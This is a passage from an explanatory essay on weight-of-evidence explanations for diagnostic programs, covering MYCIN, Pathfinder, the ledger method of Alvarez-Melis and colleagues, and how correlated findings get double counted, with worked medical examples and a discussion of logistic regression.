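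Heckerman's solution was to redefine the factor as a function of the likelihood ratio. In one version, the factor for evidence in favour is 1 − 1/LR, where LR is the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 4 becomes 0.75. MYCIN combined two positive factors x and y by the formula x + y − xy. Two factors of 0.75 therefore give 0.9375, which is exactly the factor for a ratio of 16. Under this definition, MYCIN had been multiplying likelihood ratios all along. (The rescue was only partial. MYCIN also had a formula for chains of rules, where one conclusion serves as evidence for the next, and Heckerman found that this formula can't have a probabilistic interpretation.)

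The redefinition also exposed an assumption in MYCIN, which gave each rule one fixed factor, whatever other evidence the program already had about the patient. Its creators wanted this because it kept the rules separate, but Heckerman showed that using fixed factors amounts to assuming conditional independence. Researchers of the time had turned away from probability theory partly because it seemed to force that same assumption on them.

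Heckerman suggested that a program could display each piece of evidence with its weight as an explanation. He noted that the Glasgow Dyspepsia system, a program for patients with indigestion, already showed its users weights of evidence.

Some developers saw the danger of adding weights and left evidence out to reduce it. *Experiments Using Belief Functions and Weights of Evidence incorporating Statistical Data* (2013), another paper from the 1980s, describes a program for deciding which horses with abdominal pain need surgery. The program picked the strongest finding, deleted every finding that failed a statistical test of independence from it, and repeated the process with the rest. The program in *Induction and Uncertainty Management Techniques Applied to Veterinary Medical Diagnosis* (2013) gave weights to groups of symptoms instead, and when several groups contained the same evidence,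 it used only one of them. Both methods avoid a good deal of double counting, but they also lose any additional information in the evidence they leave out.

Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, also used weights of evidence, but to justify its advice on what to look for next. The program covered more than 60 diseases and about 100 microscopic features. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) describes how a pathologist enters what she sees under the microscope and can then ask for a recommendation. In his example, she has entered three findings about the follicles, which are round clusters of cells in the node. The two leading diagnoses are early AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of the follicles. Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells and justifies this with a bar for each possible result. Their absence would move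 the odds towards hyperplasia by a factor of almost 10, while their presence would move the odds towards AIDS by a factor of more than 100.

The pathologist is deciding whether to order a test whose result will shift the evidence by either almost 10 decibans toward one of the two leading diseases or more than 20 toward the other. The same window shows what the test costs. This seems more useful than a ledger shown after the diagnosis, because she can still act on it. But the bars compare only the two leading diseases, so they don't show whether the result would make a third disease more likely. Heckerman's group also built a version that compares two groups of diseases.

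Pathfinder computes each bar given the findings already entered, so a finding that mostly repeats earlier ones gets a short bar. This requires a model of how the findings are related. An earlier version assumed that all findings were independent given the disease. Heckerman compared the two versions on 53 cases, using a set of reference probabilities to judge which diagnosis was best. The old version chose the best diagnosis in 47 cases and the new version in 50. The average expected harm from wrong diagnoses fell from 340 micromorts to 16, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The comparison rests on a handful of cases, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Correcting the model took only about 40 extra hours.

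### Ledgers for modern classifiers

Machine-learning researchers took up weights of evidence late. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) adapted them to explain models with many inputs and many possible outputs. They drew on research showing that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, and do so in small steps. Weights of evidence suit both habits because each weight compares two hypotheses and the total can be split into parts. They also cite a proof by Good that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is essentially the only measure with three properties: it depends only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, it gives the posterior when combined with the prior, and it adds up across pieces of evidence.

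Their method has four steps.

1. **Choose a comparison.** Weighing one disease against thousands of others at once would tell a doctor very little, so the method rules out diseases in stages. If the model predicts flu, the first stage might compare viral with bacterial diseases and the second might compare flu with other viral diseases. Where medicine offers no natural grouping, the program looks for a split that the evidence strongly supports and that removes about half of the remaining diseases. With 60 diseases this takes about six stages.

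2. **Group the inputs.** Cough and shortness of breath can form a respiratory group, for example, and chills and fever a temperature group.

3. **Weigh each group given the groups before it.** The weight of the temperature group is then the weight it has for someone who already knows the respiratory findings.

4. **Add up the weights.** The program displays the total, the prior and a bar for each group, and then moves on to the next stage.

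The third step prevents double counting. Write G₁, G₂ and so on for the groups of findings, D for the favoured set of diseases and D′ for the set it is compared with. The joint weight of all the findings is

W(all) = W(G₁) + W(G₂ given G₁) + W(G₃ given G₁ and G₂) + …

and each term has the form

W(G₃ given G₁ and G₂) = 10 × log₁₀ [ P(G₃ given G₁, G₂ and D) / P(G₃ given G₁, G₂ and D′) ]

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of two findings together is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Dividing this expression for D by the same expression for D′ and taking logarithms gives the formula. The derivation doesn't assume independence, so the total is exact however strongly the findings are correlated.

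The likelihood ratio shown for each finding is less stable than the total, because it can depend on the order in which the findings are counted. In Newman and Kohn's example, bluish skin had a likelihood ratio of 5 for pneumonia and a low oxygen reading had a ratio of 6. If the two signs together have a ratio of 7, the low oxygen reading contributes a factor of 6 when it is counted first, but only 1.4 when it is counted after bluish skin.

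| Order | First line | Second line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluish skin, then low oxygen | 7.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Low oxygen, then bluish skin | 7.8 | 0.7 | 8.5 |

Both ledgers are correct, but a doctor who sees the first will think the oxygen reading hardly mattered, and one who sees the second will think it was nearly all of the evidence. Each entry shows how much a finding added to the ones above it, but people are likely to read it as how important the finding was.

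Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order can affect the weights. They suggest using what is known about which findings are independent, or else choosing the order at random or by the size of the weights. A random order seems a poor choice for a hospital, since two patients with identical findings could receive different explanations.

The formula also requires many conditional probabilities. To weigh the fifth group, the program needs data on how often those findings occur among patients with each combination of the first four. A model that doesn't compute such probabilities needs a second model to estimate them. Where this isn't feasible, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues allow the program to weigh each group as if it were the only one, which again assumes conditional independence. The order of the groups then doesn't matter, but the total is no longer exact if the findings are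 correlated.

When the model is a black box, the second model learns from its predictions and not from the patients' true diagnoses. A weight of 6 decibans for cough then means that cough is four times as common among patients whom the black box labels as having flu as among the rest. The ratio may be different for patients who actually have flu. Learning from the predictions is the right choice for explaining the black box, but the ledger is then a post-hoc explanation, because the black box didn't add up these weights to reach its predictions.

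### What the tests measured

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues first tested whether a program can estimate the weights from a limited sample. They trained a classifier that computes its own weights exactly, hid those weights, and fitted a second model to the classifier's predictions. The estimates approached the true weights as the sample grew, and lost accuracy only gradually as the number of inputs increased.

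Both models in this test assumed that the inputs are independent within each class. The shortcut therefore could not cause any error, because the classifier being explained made the same assumption. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues point this out and say that they did not measure the error from assuming independence. The test shows that sampling error is manageable, but it does not show how wrong the ledger would be for a model that uses the correlations between its inputs.

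The second test measured robustness. An explanation shouldn't change drastically when a patient's temperature changes by a tenth of a degree, but it shouldn't ignore the inputs either. The researchers made small changes to inputs and compared the resulting changes in the weights with those in two popular attribution scores, LIME and SHAP. (LIME fits a simple model around a single case, and SHAP computes Shapley values, which a later section explains.) On all but one of the benchmark datasets, the weights of evidence were on average at least as close to the ideal as the other two. The classifier again assumed independence. A robust explanation can also be inaccurate, because a ledger that double-counts the same two findings for every patient can still be very stable.

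The third test was a study of ten machine-learning practitioners, chosen at random from 41 survey respondents. They worked through a roughly 40-minute tutorial that used invented flu patients, then used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories. For one article, which the model classified as world news with 99% confidence, the tool showed a prior of −1.09 and a total weight of 5.69, which sum to 4.60 (in natural logarithms, not decibans).

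Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on priors, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly. They still managed to answer questions in the main study that depended on priors. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up the information indirectly from the probabilities on the screen. Some participants also confused a negative weight with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers because of it. The staged explanations worked better, and seven of the ten used them to answer accurately why the model had ruled out certain categories.

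The participants build models for a living, and they had a tutorial and an average of 1.7 hours. A doctor in an emergency department has no tutorial and much less time. Doctors may be more used to thinking about how common a disease is, so the result might not apply to them exactly, but it gives no reason to expect that they will find priors easy.

The study could not show whether people notice double counting. The tutorial told participants to assume that the symptoms were independent, although they included fever and chills. The code in the study's notebook shows that the tool also treated the 53 measurements of each article as independent. Several of these were closely related, such as the share of unique words and the share of unique words excluding very common ones like "the". Nobody asked the participants whether two bars might represent the same evidence.

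The method has not become popular. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, list four earlier uses of weights of evidence in explaining AI and believe there are few others. One line of work has developed the display into a tool for decisions. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), the tool shows evidence for and against every hypothesis. A later section covers experiments with such displays.

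### Reading a ledger

The ledger's best feature is probably that it separates the prior from the evidence. People tend to neglect how common a disease is when they interpret a test, and a posterior of 92% alone doesn't help, because it combines the two. With a ledger, a family doctor can see that the starting figure of −6.0 came from an emergency department. If only 5% of her own patients with such pain have appendicitis, she can replace it with −12.8, which lowers the total to 4.0 decibans and the probability to 72%. This assumes that the likelihood ratios are the same among her patients, which she would have to check.

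The ledger also shows the evidence against a diagnosis. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) shows one for a breast tumour that a model classified as malignant. The prior was slightly against malignancy, and so were the radius and area of the cells, but two measures of cell shape outweighed them. A pathologist who disagrees with the model can see which evidence to question first. She might also notice that this classifier counts radius and area as separate pieces of evidence, although they are nearly the same measurement.

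A doctor can check each line of the explanation, for example by comparing the +6.0 for raised white cells with the likelihood ratio in a published study. She can't do this with most attribution scores.

In return, the reader has to understand a logarithmic scale and know which base it uses. Even the tutorial for the ten practitioners mixed two bases. It gave the weight of a doubling of the odds as 0.30, which is a base-10 logarithm, but a table a few paragraphs later gave the weight of a tenfold increase as 2.3, which is a natural logarithm. On the natural scale, a doubling would be 0.69.

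Verbal labels avoid the arithmetic, but they describe the finding, and a hurried reader will probably apply them to the diagnosis. The same table lists a likelihood ratio above 100 as "decisive", yet if one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a finding with a ratio of 100 raises the probability to only 9%.

Shortening the list can also mislead. To avoid clutter, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only weights above a threshold, and mention Good's rule of thumb of 2, which in natural logarithms is a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. None of the invented patient's three findings would reach that threshold, although together they multiply her odds by 48 if they are independent. The ledger would show a prior of 20% and a posterior of 92%, but none of the findings that account for the change.

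The reader also needs to know which alternative the program is comparing the diagnosis with. A fever might be strong evidence for flu over allergies but almost no evidence for flu over other viral infections, so a line that reads "fever, +6.0" is incomplete without the alternative.

The hardest thing for a doctor to judge is whether the lines of the explanation can be added. Published studies mostly report the likelihood ratio of a finding on its own, so those are the weights she can check. Weights add up correctly when each is calculated given all the earlier findings, but she will rarely find a study of, for example, C-reactive protein in patients who already have raised white cells. A developer who wants every line to match the literature will therefore be tempted to add up single-finding weights, whether or not the findings are independent.

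## What goes wrong when correlated findings are added up

The ledger gave the invented patient a 92% probability of appendicitis by counting her raised white cells and raised C-reactive protein as separate evidence. Both respond to inflammation, so they are probably correlated. The size of the error depends on how often the two findings occur together in patients with appendicitis and in patients without it.

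### The correction to the product

Write A and B for the findings and D for the disease. The likelihood ratio of the two findings together is the share of patients with the disease who have both, divided by the share of other patients who have both. By the chain rule, this is

joint ratio = ratio of A × P(B given A and D) / P(B given A and no D)

A program that multiplies single ratios uses P(B given D) / P(B given no D) in place of the last fraction. The true joint ratio is therefore the product of the single ratios times a correction:

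joint ratio = ratio of A × ratio of B × correction

correction = [P(B given A and D) / P(B given D)] ÷ [P(B given A and no D) / P(B given no D)]

The first bracket is the factor by which B becomes more common among patients with the disease when A is present. The second is the same factor for patients without the disease. Under conditional independence both brackets are 1, so the correction is 1 and multiplying is correct. If both brackets were 1.2, the findings would be correlated but the correction for this pair of results would still be 1, so the error arises only when the factor differs between the two groups.

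In practice the second bracket is often the larger one, partly because no share can exceed 100%. Useful findings are common in patients with the disease and rare in others. A finding that 80% of patients with the disease have can become at most 1.25 times as common among them, while one that 20% of other patients have can become up to five times as common. Positive correlation can therefore make the product too large by a much bigger factor than it can make it too small.

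### The two blood tests

Suppose the hospital finds that, among patients with raised white cells, C-reactive protein is raised in 90% of those with appendicitis and 60% of those without. Among all patients, it is still raised in 80% of those with appendicitis and 20% of those without. The first bracket is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the second is 0.6/0.2, or 3. The correction is therefore 1.125/3, or 0.375, and the joint ratio is 16 × 0.375 = 6. In decibans, the joint weight is 7.8 instead of 12.0.

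Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have appendicitis. The table compares the actual counts with the counts that independence would imply.

| Blood tests | Appendicitis, actual | Appendicitis, if independent | No appendicitis, actual | No appendicitis, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raised | 144 | 128 | 96 | 32 |
| Only white cells raised | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Only C-reactive protein raised | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
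| Both normal | 24 | 8 | 576 | 512 |

On these tests alone, a patient with both results raised has a 60% probability of appendicitis (144 out of 240), but adding the findings as if they were independent gives 80%. With one raised and one normal, both calculations give 20%, because the two results cancel out. With both normal, the probability is 4.0%, but adding the findings gives 1.5%.

Most of the error at the top comes from the patients without appendicitis. Three times as many of them have both tests raised as we would expect if the tests were independent, presumably because they have some other inflammation. Newman and Kohn give a similar explanation for two liver enzymes, AST and LD. Muscle injury can raise both, so high values of both are weaker evidence of liver damage than the product of the two ratios suggests.

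Double counting also exaggerates the evidence against a disease, and this error is easier to overlook and may be more dangerous. Of the 600 patients with two normal tests, 24 have appendicitis, but a program that treats the tests as independent would predict about 9, or 1.5%. If the hospital sent home everyone whose predicted probability was below 2%, it would send home all 24.

The invented patient also has migration of pain, with a ratio of 3. If this finding is independent of the blood tests, her odds of appendicitis are 0.25 × 6 × 3 = 4.5, which is a probability of 82% instead of the ledger's 92%. A surgeon may operate at either probability, but the chance that she doesn't have appendicitis is 18%, more than twice the ledger's 8%.

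The second test counts for less only when it agrees with the first, because the doctor already expected it to agree. Once she knows the white cells are raised, a raised C-reactive protein has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and adds only 1.8 decibans. Among patients with raised white cells, C-reactive protein is normal in 10% of those with appendicitis and 40% of those without, so a normal result still subtracts the full 6.0 decibans.

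### What single ratios leave open

The correction cannot be calculated from the two tests' separate ratios. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* points out that it requires records of patients who had both tests.

Single ratios do limit the answer. Both tests could be raised in 60% to 80% of patients with appendicitis and in zero to 20% of those without, so the joint ratio could be anything from 3 upwards, and the invented patient's probability of appendicitis given the two blood tests could be anything from 43% to 100%. If the doctor assumes that the tests are not negatively correlated in either group, the ratio lies between 3.2 and 20, and the probability between 44% and 83%. *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming* describes a program that calculates such limits automatically. A range of 44% to 83% accurately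 reflects what is known, but it may not help a surgeon much.

### Sums that are too small, and copies

Correlation can also make the product too small. If C-reactive protein were raised in 90% of patients with appendicitis and raised white cells, but still in only 20% of patients with raised white cells and no appendicitis, the joint ratio would be 4 × 4.5 = 18, not 16. Both tests would be raised together more often than if they were independent in patients with appendicitis, but not in patients without it.

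Negative correlation among patients without the disease has a larger effect. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when one test depends negatively on another, a positive first result makes the second test less sensitive. Similarly, a false positive on the first test can make a false positive on the second less likely. Suppose one common illness causes the first finding and a different one causes the second. Few patients without the disease have both illnesses, so few have both findings, and the combination is much stronger evidence than the product suggests. If only 5% of patients without the disease who have the first finding also have the second, instead of 20%, two ratios of 4 combine to 64 instead of 16. A developer who reduced every weight slightly as a precaution would underestimate the evidence even more in such cases.

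At the other extreme, the second finding is a copy of the first. Suppose software reads the same white cell count from the laboratory system, a doctor's note and a referral letter. It multiplies the odds by 4 three times, or by 64 in total, and raises the patient's probability from 20% to 94%. Counting the result once gives the correct figure, 50%. Counting k copies of a finding raises its likelihood ratio to the power k, which multiplies its weight by k, so even weak evidence can look strong. A finding with a ratio of 1.3 should raise the patient's probability from 20% to about 25%, but ten copies raise it to 78%.

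Most correlated findings only partly duplicate each other, but many of them together can have the same effect. Suppose five blood tests indicate appendicitis only by indicating inflammation, and knowing for certain that the patient has inflammation would give a likelihood ratio of 8. No combination of results from the five tests can then have a ratio above 8, but if each result has a ratio of 4, multiplying them gives 1,024.

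### Measured cases

Multiplying likelihood ratios for ultrasound signs of Down syndrome produces an error about as large as the one in the invented example. According to Newman and Kohn, a thick layer of fluid at the neck has a likelihood ratio of 7.0 and a missing nasal bone has one of 27.8. Their product is 194, but the observed ratio for fetuses with both signs is 68.8. About 6% of the fetuses had Down syndrome. From that starting probability, the product gives a 92.5% chance of Down syndrome when both signs are present, while the observed ratio gives 81%. The chance of normal chromosomes is therefore 19% rather than 7.5%.

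Again the error comes mainly from the group without the disease. If the two signs were independent within each group, about 146 of the 333 fetuses with Down syndrome would have both, but 158 did. About 12 of the 5,223 normal fetuses would have both, but 36 did. The two brackets are 1.08 and about 3, very close to those for the invented blood tests.

Even a weak correlation in healthy people can cause large errors when findings are added up. In *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994) studied blood tests in 441 people with normal thyroids and 261 with thyroid disease. In one pair of tests, the first measured the total amount of a hormone and the second measured only the part not bound to proteins. The correlation coefficient between them (0 for no linear relation, 1 for a perfect one) was 0.81 in patients and only 0.28 in healthy people.

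If the tests were independent, 99.8% of healthy people would avoid a double positive. The observed figure was 98.6%, so double false positives were seven times as common as expected. With 27 healthy people for every patient, independence would mean that 90.3% of people with two positive tests have the disease, but the data give 64.9%. With 81 healthy people per patient, the figures are 73.5% and 35.1%. The 35.1% estimate is rough, with a range of 22.6% to 62.4%, but the whole range is below 73.5%.

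Chiecchio and colleagues also tried a mathematical model that used the measured correlations, but it still gave 51.0%, compared with 35.1% in the data. They explain that an average correlation describes healthy people badly at the extremes, where false positives occur. Their suggested rule of thumb is that laboratories reject independence if the correlation is above 0.3. Laboratories using this rule would have caught the problem here, but only because the correlation among patients was above 0.3; it was below 0.3 among healthy people, who produced most of the error.

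Some teaching material recommends multiplying likelihood ratios without warning that the tests might be correlated. *Using likelihood ratios to analyze a series of tests*, a page from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes a patient with a 20% probability of coronary artery disease, an exercise test with a ratio of 4.2 and a heart scan with a ratio of 11.8. Multiplying the ratios gives 49.56, which raises the probability to 93%. But the two tests are very likely correlated, since both depend on how severely the arteries are narrowed. If the scan's ratio fell to 5 after a positive exercise test, the probability would be 84%. The actual ratio might be higher or lower than 5, but a student who follows the page has no reason to look for it.

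A program can also double-count a finding that is already part of the prior. Suppose a colleague gives the invented patient a 50% probability because of her raised white cells. If the software then counts the white cells again, the probability rises to 80%. This error is particularly hard to see in the ledger, because the prior appears as a single number and the findings behind it aren't listed separately.

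A positive urine dipstick was weaker evidence in patients whom clinicians already thought likely to be infected, but a negative one was stronger evidence. Newman and Kohn's figures give the negative result a likelihood ratio of 0.19 in these patients and 0.56 in the others. This roughly fits the pattern in the blood tests, where only results that agreed with the earlier evidence lost weight. Whatever the cause, a program that discounted both positive and negative dipsticks in these patients would underuse the negative result, which is the test's most useful one.

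### A correct total without correct shares

Suppose the program uses the correct joint ratio of 6 for the two blood tests. It shows a total of 7.8 decibans, and the patient's probability is right. But the share of the total printed beside each test depends on the order, as with bluish skin and low oxygen. The test processed first gets 6.0 decibans and the other gets 1.8. The two tests are equally good, so the data give no reason to prefer either order. Newman and Kohn draw the calculation for the Down syndrome data in both orders. If the neck measurement comes first, the probability rises from 6% to 31% and then to 81%. If the nasal bone comes first, it rises from 6% to 64% and then to 81%. The neck measurement accounts for 25 percentage points in the first order and 17 in the second.

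"How much did C-reactive protein contribute?" can mean how much evidence the test provides alone (6.0 decibans) or how much would be lost without it (1.8). With independent findings, the two answers are the same. Here, the amounts each test provides alone add up to 12.0 decibans, which is more than the tests provide together, while the two losses add up to only 3.5. Either test would have provided the remaining 4.3 decibans, so they don't belong to one test more than to the other.

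This matters when a doctor uses the list to correct an error. Suppose the program correctly gives a probability of 60% based on the two blood tests, and she then discovers that the C-reactive protein result belongs to another patient. If the list shows 1.8 beside C-reactive protein, she subtracts 1.8 from the total and gets 50%, which is right for a patient with raised white cells and no other test. If the list shows 6.0, she subtracts 6.0 and gets 27%, which is too low. Both lists have the correct total, but she can remove the C-reactive protein result by subtraction only with the first. If the white cell result had been the wrong one, subtraction would have worked only with the second list.

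A program can avoid the choice by showing one line for both tests, but the doctor then can't see what each test contributed. A later section covers this kind of grouping.

### Why the method often works anyway

Programs that assume independence have a fairly good record in choosing diagnoses. The classic example is the program for acute abdominal pain that the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues developed in Leeds. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes how a terminal in a busy clinical department sent data on each patient to a computer, which applied Bayes' rule and displayed a probability for each disease. The program treated the findings as conditionally independent.

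The Leeds group tested its program on 304 patients admitted with abdominal pain in 1971. The disease with the highest probability was the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, while the most senior clinician on each case was right in 79.6%. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It wrongly predicted appendicitis in 6 patients whose pain had no specific cause, while the clinicians did so in 27.

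Impressive results for computer-aided diagnosis did not hold up everywhere. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested a program for diagnosing abdominal pain and an amended version of it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original was right in 48 to 59% of cases and the amended version in 56 to 62%, while clinicians were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. That conclusion seems too strong, since the poor results might reflect differences between hospitals in their patients or in how doctors recorded findings. The trial does not show how much of the error came from assuming that findings were independent.

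In radiology, a similar calculation did significantly better than experts. In *Determining the likelihood of malignancy in solitary pulmonary nodules with Bayesian analysis* (1993), four radiologists estimated the probability of cancer for 66 lung nodules. Two others only described the nodules, and a calculation combined their findings using likelihood ratios from earlier work. With so few readers, part of the difference could be due to which radiologists were in each group. People also tend to neglect correlation, as a later section shows, so a method can double-count some evidence and still be more accurate than a radiologist's unaided judgement.

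The main reason for this success is that choosing a diagnosis requires only ranking the diagnoses in the right order. If the true probability of appendicitis is 60% and the program calculates 80%, appendicitis is still the most likely diagnosis. Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani showed in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (1997) that a program that assumes independence can make the best possible choices even when the assumption is badly wrong. Zero-one loss counts only whether each choice is right or wrong, so their result does not extend to the probabilities themselves.

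Suppose the prior is even, one finding has weight a, an independent finding has weight c, and the program counts the first finding twice. The correct total is a + c, but the program computes 2a + c. If both findings point the same way, the two totals have the same sign and the program picks the right diagnosis. If they point in opposite directions, it picks the wrong one only when c is larger in magnitude than a but less than twice as large. In all other cases, it gives the right diagnosis with the wrong probability.

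The invented patients with abdominal pain show both effects. Adding migration of pain to the blood tests gives six kinds of patients.

| Blood tests | Migration of pain | Patients per 1,000 | Probability if independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raised | Yes | 106 | 92% | 82% |
| Both raised | No | 134 | 67% | 43% |
| One raised | Yes | 45 | 43% | 43% |
| One raised | No | 115 | 11% | 11% |
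| Neither raised | Yes | 130 | 4.5% | 11% |
| Neither raised | No | 470 | 0.8% | 2.0% |

A program that predicts appendicitis whenever the probability is above 50% makes the wrong choice only in the second row. It is right for 84.8% of the 1,000 patients, and would be right for 86.7% with the correct joint ratio. Accuracy therefore falls by only about two percentage points, although the stated probability is wrong for more than four fifths of the patients.

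The program can also rank patients in the wrong order. Patients in the second and third rows have the same actual probability, 43%, but the program gives them 67% and 43%. If only one of them could have an immediate scan, the program would always choose the patient with two raised blood tests over the one with migrated pain. Correlated findings stay in the right order relative to each other, but the program gives them too much weight compared with independent evidence.

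In *Idiot's Bayes: Not So Stupid After All?* (2001), David Hand and Keming Yu discuss another reason for the method's success. A program that assumes independence estimates far fewer numbers, so its estimates vary less from one sample of patients to the next. This can outweigh the error from ignoring correlation. They also point out that developers have often already dropped findings that largely repeat others, so the rest tend to be less correlated.

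The first of these advantages is large for rare diseases. Five findings, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. The Leeds trial included eight patients with pancreatitis, so at least 24 of the combinations would have had no pancreatitis patient. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, names the lack of data for estimating probabilities as the main practical difficulty in using Bayes' theorem. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, still tried to do without the assumption, using hospital records of patients with abdominal pain, each with one of nine final diagnoses. But a developer with a few hundred records may well get better diagnoses by assuming independence than by estimating a probability for every combination.

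This is a good defence of the method for choosing a diagnosis, but a much weaker one of the ledger as an explanation, because the ledger also shows how strong the evidence is. A doctor often needs to know this, for example when deciding whether a patient can safely go home. The earlier version of Pathfinder, which assumed independence, chose the best diagnosis almost as often as its successor, but its average expected harm was about twenty times as high.

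### Detecting the fault

Double counting makes predictions too extreme, especially for patients whose correlated findings agree. A hospital can check for this using patients whose final diagnosis is known and whose data the developer didn't use. It groups them by how many of their correlated findings agree, then compares the average predicted probability in each group with the share who had the disease.

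For the two blood tests, the comparison would look like this:

| Blood tests | Patients | Cases the program expects | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raised | 240 | 192 | 144 |
| One raised | 160 | 32 | 32 |
| Both normal | 600 | 9 | 24 |

Comparing predicted and actual cases for each combination of test results is more informative than comparing the totals. The program predicts 233 cases in total and the hospital finds 200. A prior that is too high could explain the difference, but it would make the program predict too many cases in every group. Here the program predicts too many cases where both tests are raised, too few where both are normal, and exactly the right number where the results are mixed. Weights that are too large for reasons other than correlation can also produce extreme predictions, so the hospital should then count directly how often the two findings occur together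 in patients with the disease and in patients without it.

The upper end is fairly easy to check. Among 50 patients with both tests raised, the program predicts 40 cases and the hospital would find about 30, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The lower end needs far more patients. Among 50 with two normal tests, the program predicts about one case and the hospital would find about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital also has to follow up the patients it sent home, because some of the missed cases will be treated elsewhere, and leaving them out would make the program look better calibrated than it is.

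Sometimes there is no reliable final diagnosis to compare with. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* deals with this problem for a bacterial infection. The standard test was to grow the bacteria in a laboratory, but it seemed to miss many cases. The researchers therefore fitted a model to the results of five tests, treating each patient's true condition as unknown and the tests as conditionally independent. The model predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did. A gap this large would be unlikely if the model were right (Bayesian p-value 0.015).

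A developer who finds such a pattern has to estimate the weights of all the findings together, because shrinking every weight by the same factor would also weaken evidence that nobody had double-counted. Multiplying the weights by about 0.65 would reduce the two blood tests from 12.0 decibans to the correct 7.8, but it would also reduce migration of pain from 4.8 to 3.1. The invented patient's probability would then fall to 75% instead of the correct 82%.

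## Point scores and additive models fitted to all findings together

A developer can avoid most double counting by estimating the weights of all the findings together, using the records of patients who had every test and whose final diagnosis is known. The standard method, logistic regression, reduces the weights of correlated findings and leaves those of independent findings unchanged, but a doctor can no longer compare the weights with published likelihood ratios.

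### How regression divides the credit

For the two blood tests, logistic regression assumes that

log odds of appendicitis = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 if white cells are raised and 0 if they are normal, and x₂ is the same for C-reactive protein. The constant a is the log odds for a patient with two normal tests, and b₁ and b₂ are the weights. The computer searches for the three numbers that make the diagnoses in the records most probable. With those numbers, the formula predicts the right number of cases among patients with raised white cells, and also among patients with raised C-reactive protein.

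A program that adds up weights estimated separately for each finding fails this condition. Of the 320 invented patients with raised white cells, it predicts that 208 have appendicitis (192 of those who also have raised C-reactive protein and 16 of those who don't), but only 160 do. The weights have to be lowered until the predicted and actual counts match.

With so few groups of patients, we can calculate the weights by hand. The odds of appendicitis are 1/24 if both tests are normal, 1/4 if one is raised and 3/2 if both are, so each raised test multiplies the odds by 6. This multiplier is the odds ratio, and its logarithm is the weight b. On its own, each test has an odds ratio of 16, which is the likelihood ratio of a raised result (4) divided by that of a normal one (1/4). If we assumed the tests were independent, we would use 16 for each.

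| Blood tests | Actual share with appendicitis | Regression (6 per test) | Independence (16 per test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| One raised | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both raised | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Real data rarely fit this well, because three numbers can't usually reproduce the shares in four groups. In Newman and Kohn's Down syndrome data, the odds ratios are 17.4 for a thick neck measurement and 87.0 for a missing nasal bone when each is used alone. When the two are fitted together, the odds ratios fall to 8.7 and 53.0. For a fetus with both signs, the regression gives an 85% probability of Down syndrome, while assuming independence gives 92.5%. The actual figure is 81%, so the regression removes about two thirds of the error that comes from assuming independence.

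The rest of the error arises because a missing nasal bone multiplies the odds by about 71 in fetuses with a normal neck measurement and by about 36 in those with a thick one, while the regression uses 53 for both. An interaction term, an extra weight that applies only when both signs are present, would fix this, but Newman and Kohn think it is probably unnecessary here.

Regression also needs enough patients with the disease. Seymour, Green and colleagues, in *Risk prediction in medicine and surgery*, cite a rule of thumb of at least five such patients for every variable in the equation. The Leeds trial of abdominal pain had eight patients with pancreatitis, which by this rule is enough for an equation with only one finding.

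### What a fitted weight means

The odds ratio of 6 compares patients with raised and normal white cells who have the same C-reactive protein result. A doctor who looks up a study of white cells alone will find a likelihood ratio of 4, or an odds ratio of 16, and may think the program is wrong. Both odds ratios are correct, but the one from the study compares patients whose C-reactive protein results may differ.

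For the same reason, a developer can't copy the odds ratio of 6 for white cells into another program. If that program doesn't use C-reactive protein, the right ratio is 16. If it uses C-reactive protein and a third test for inflammation, the right ratio is probably below 6.

Sometimes a finding's fitted weight even has the opposite sign from its association with the outcome when considered alone. *Identifying patients at high risk for antibiotic treatment following hospital admission* reports that patients without planned surgery were more likely to need antibiotics (odds ratio 1.59), but the same variable had a negative weight in the joint model. To calculate points for the hospital score, the developers replaced it with its opposite, "elective surgery planned". A doctor who saw only the final list would read planned surgery as a reason to expect antibiotics, although patients with planned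 surgery were less likely to need them in the simple comparison.

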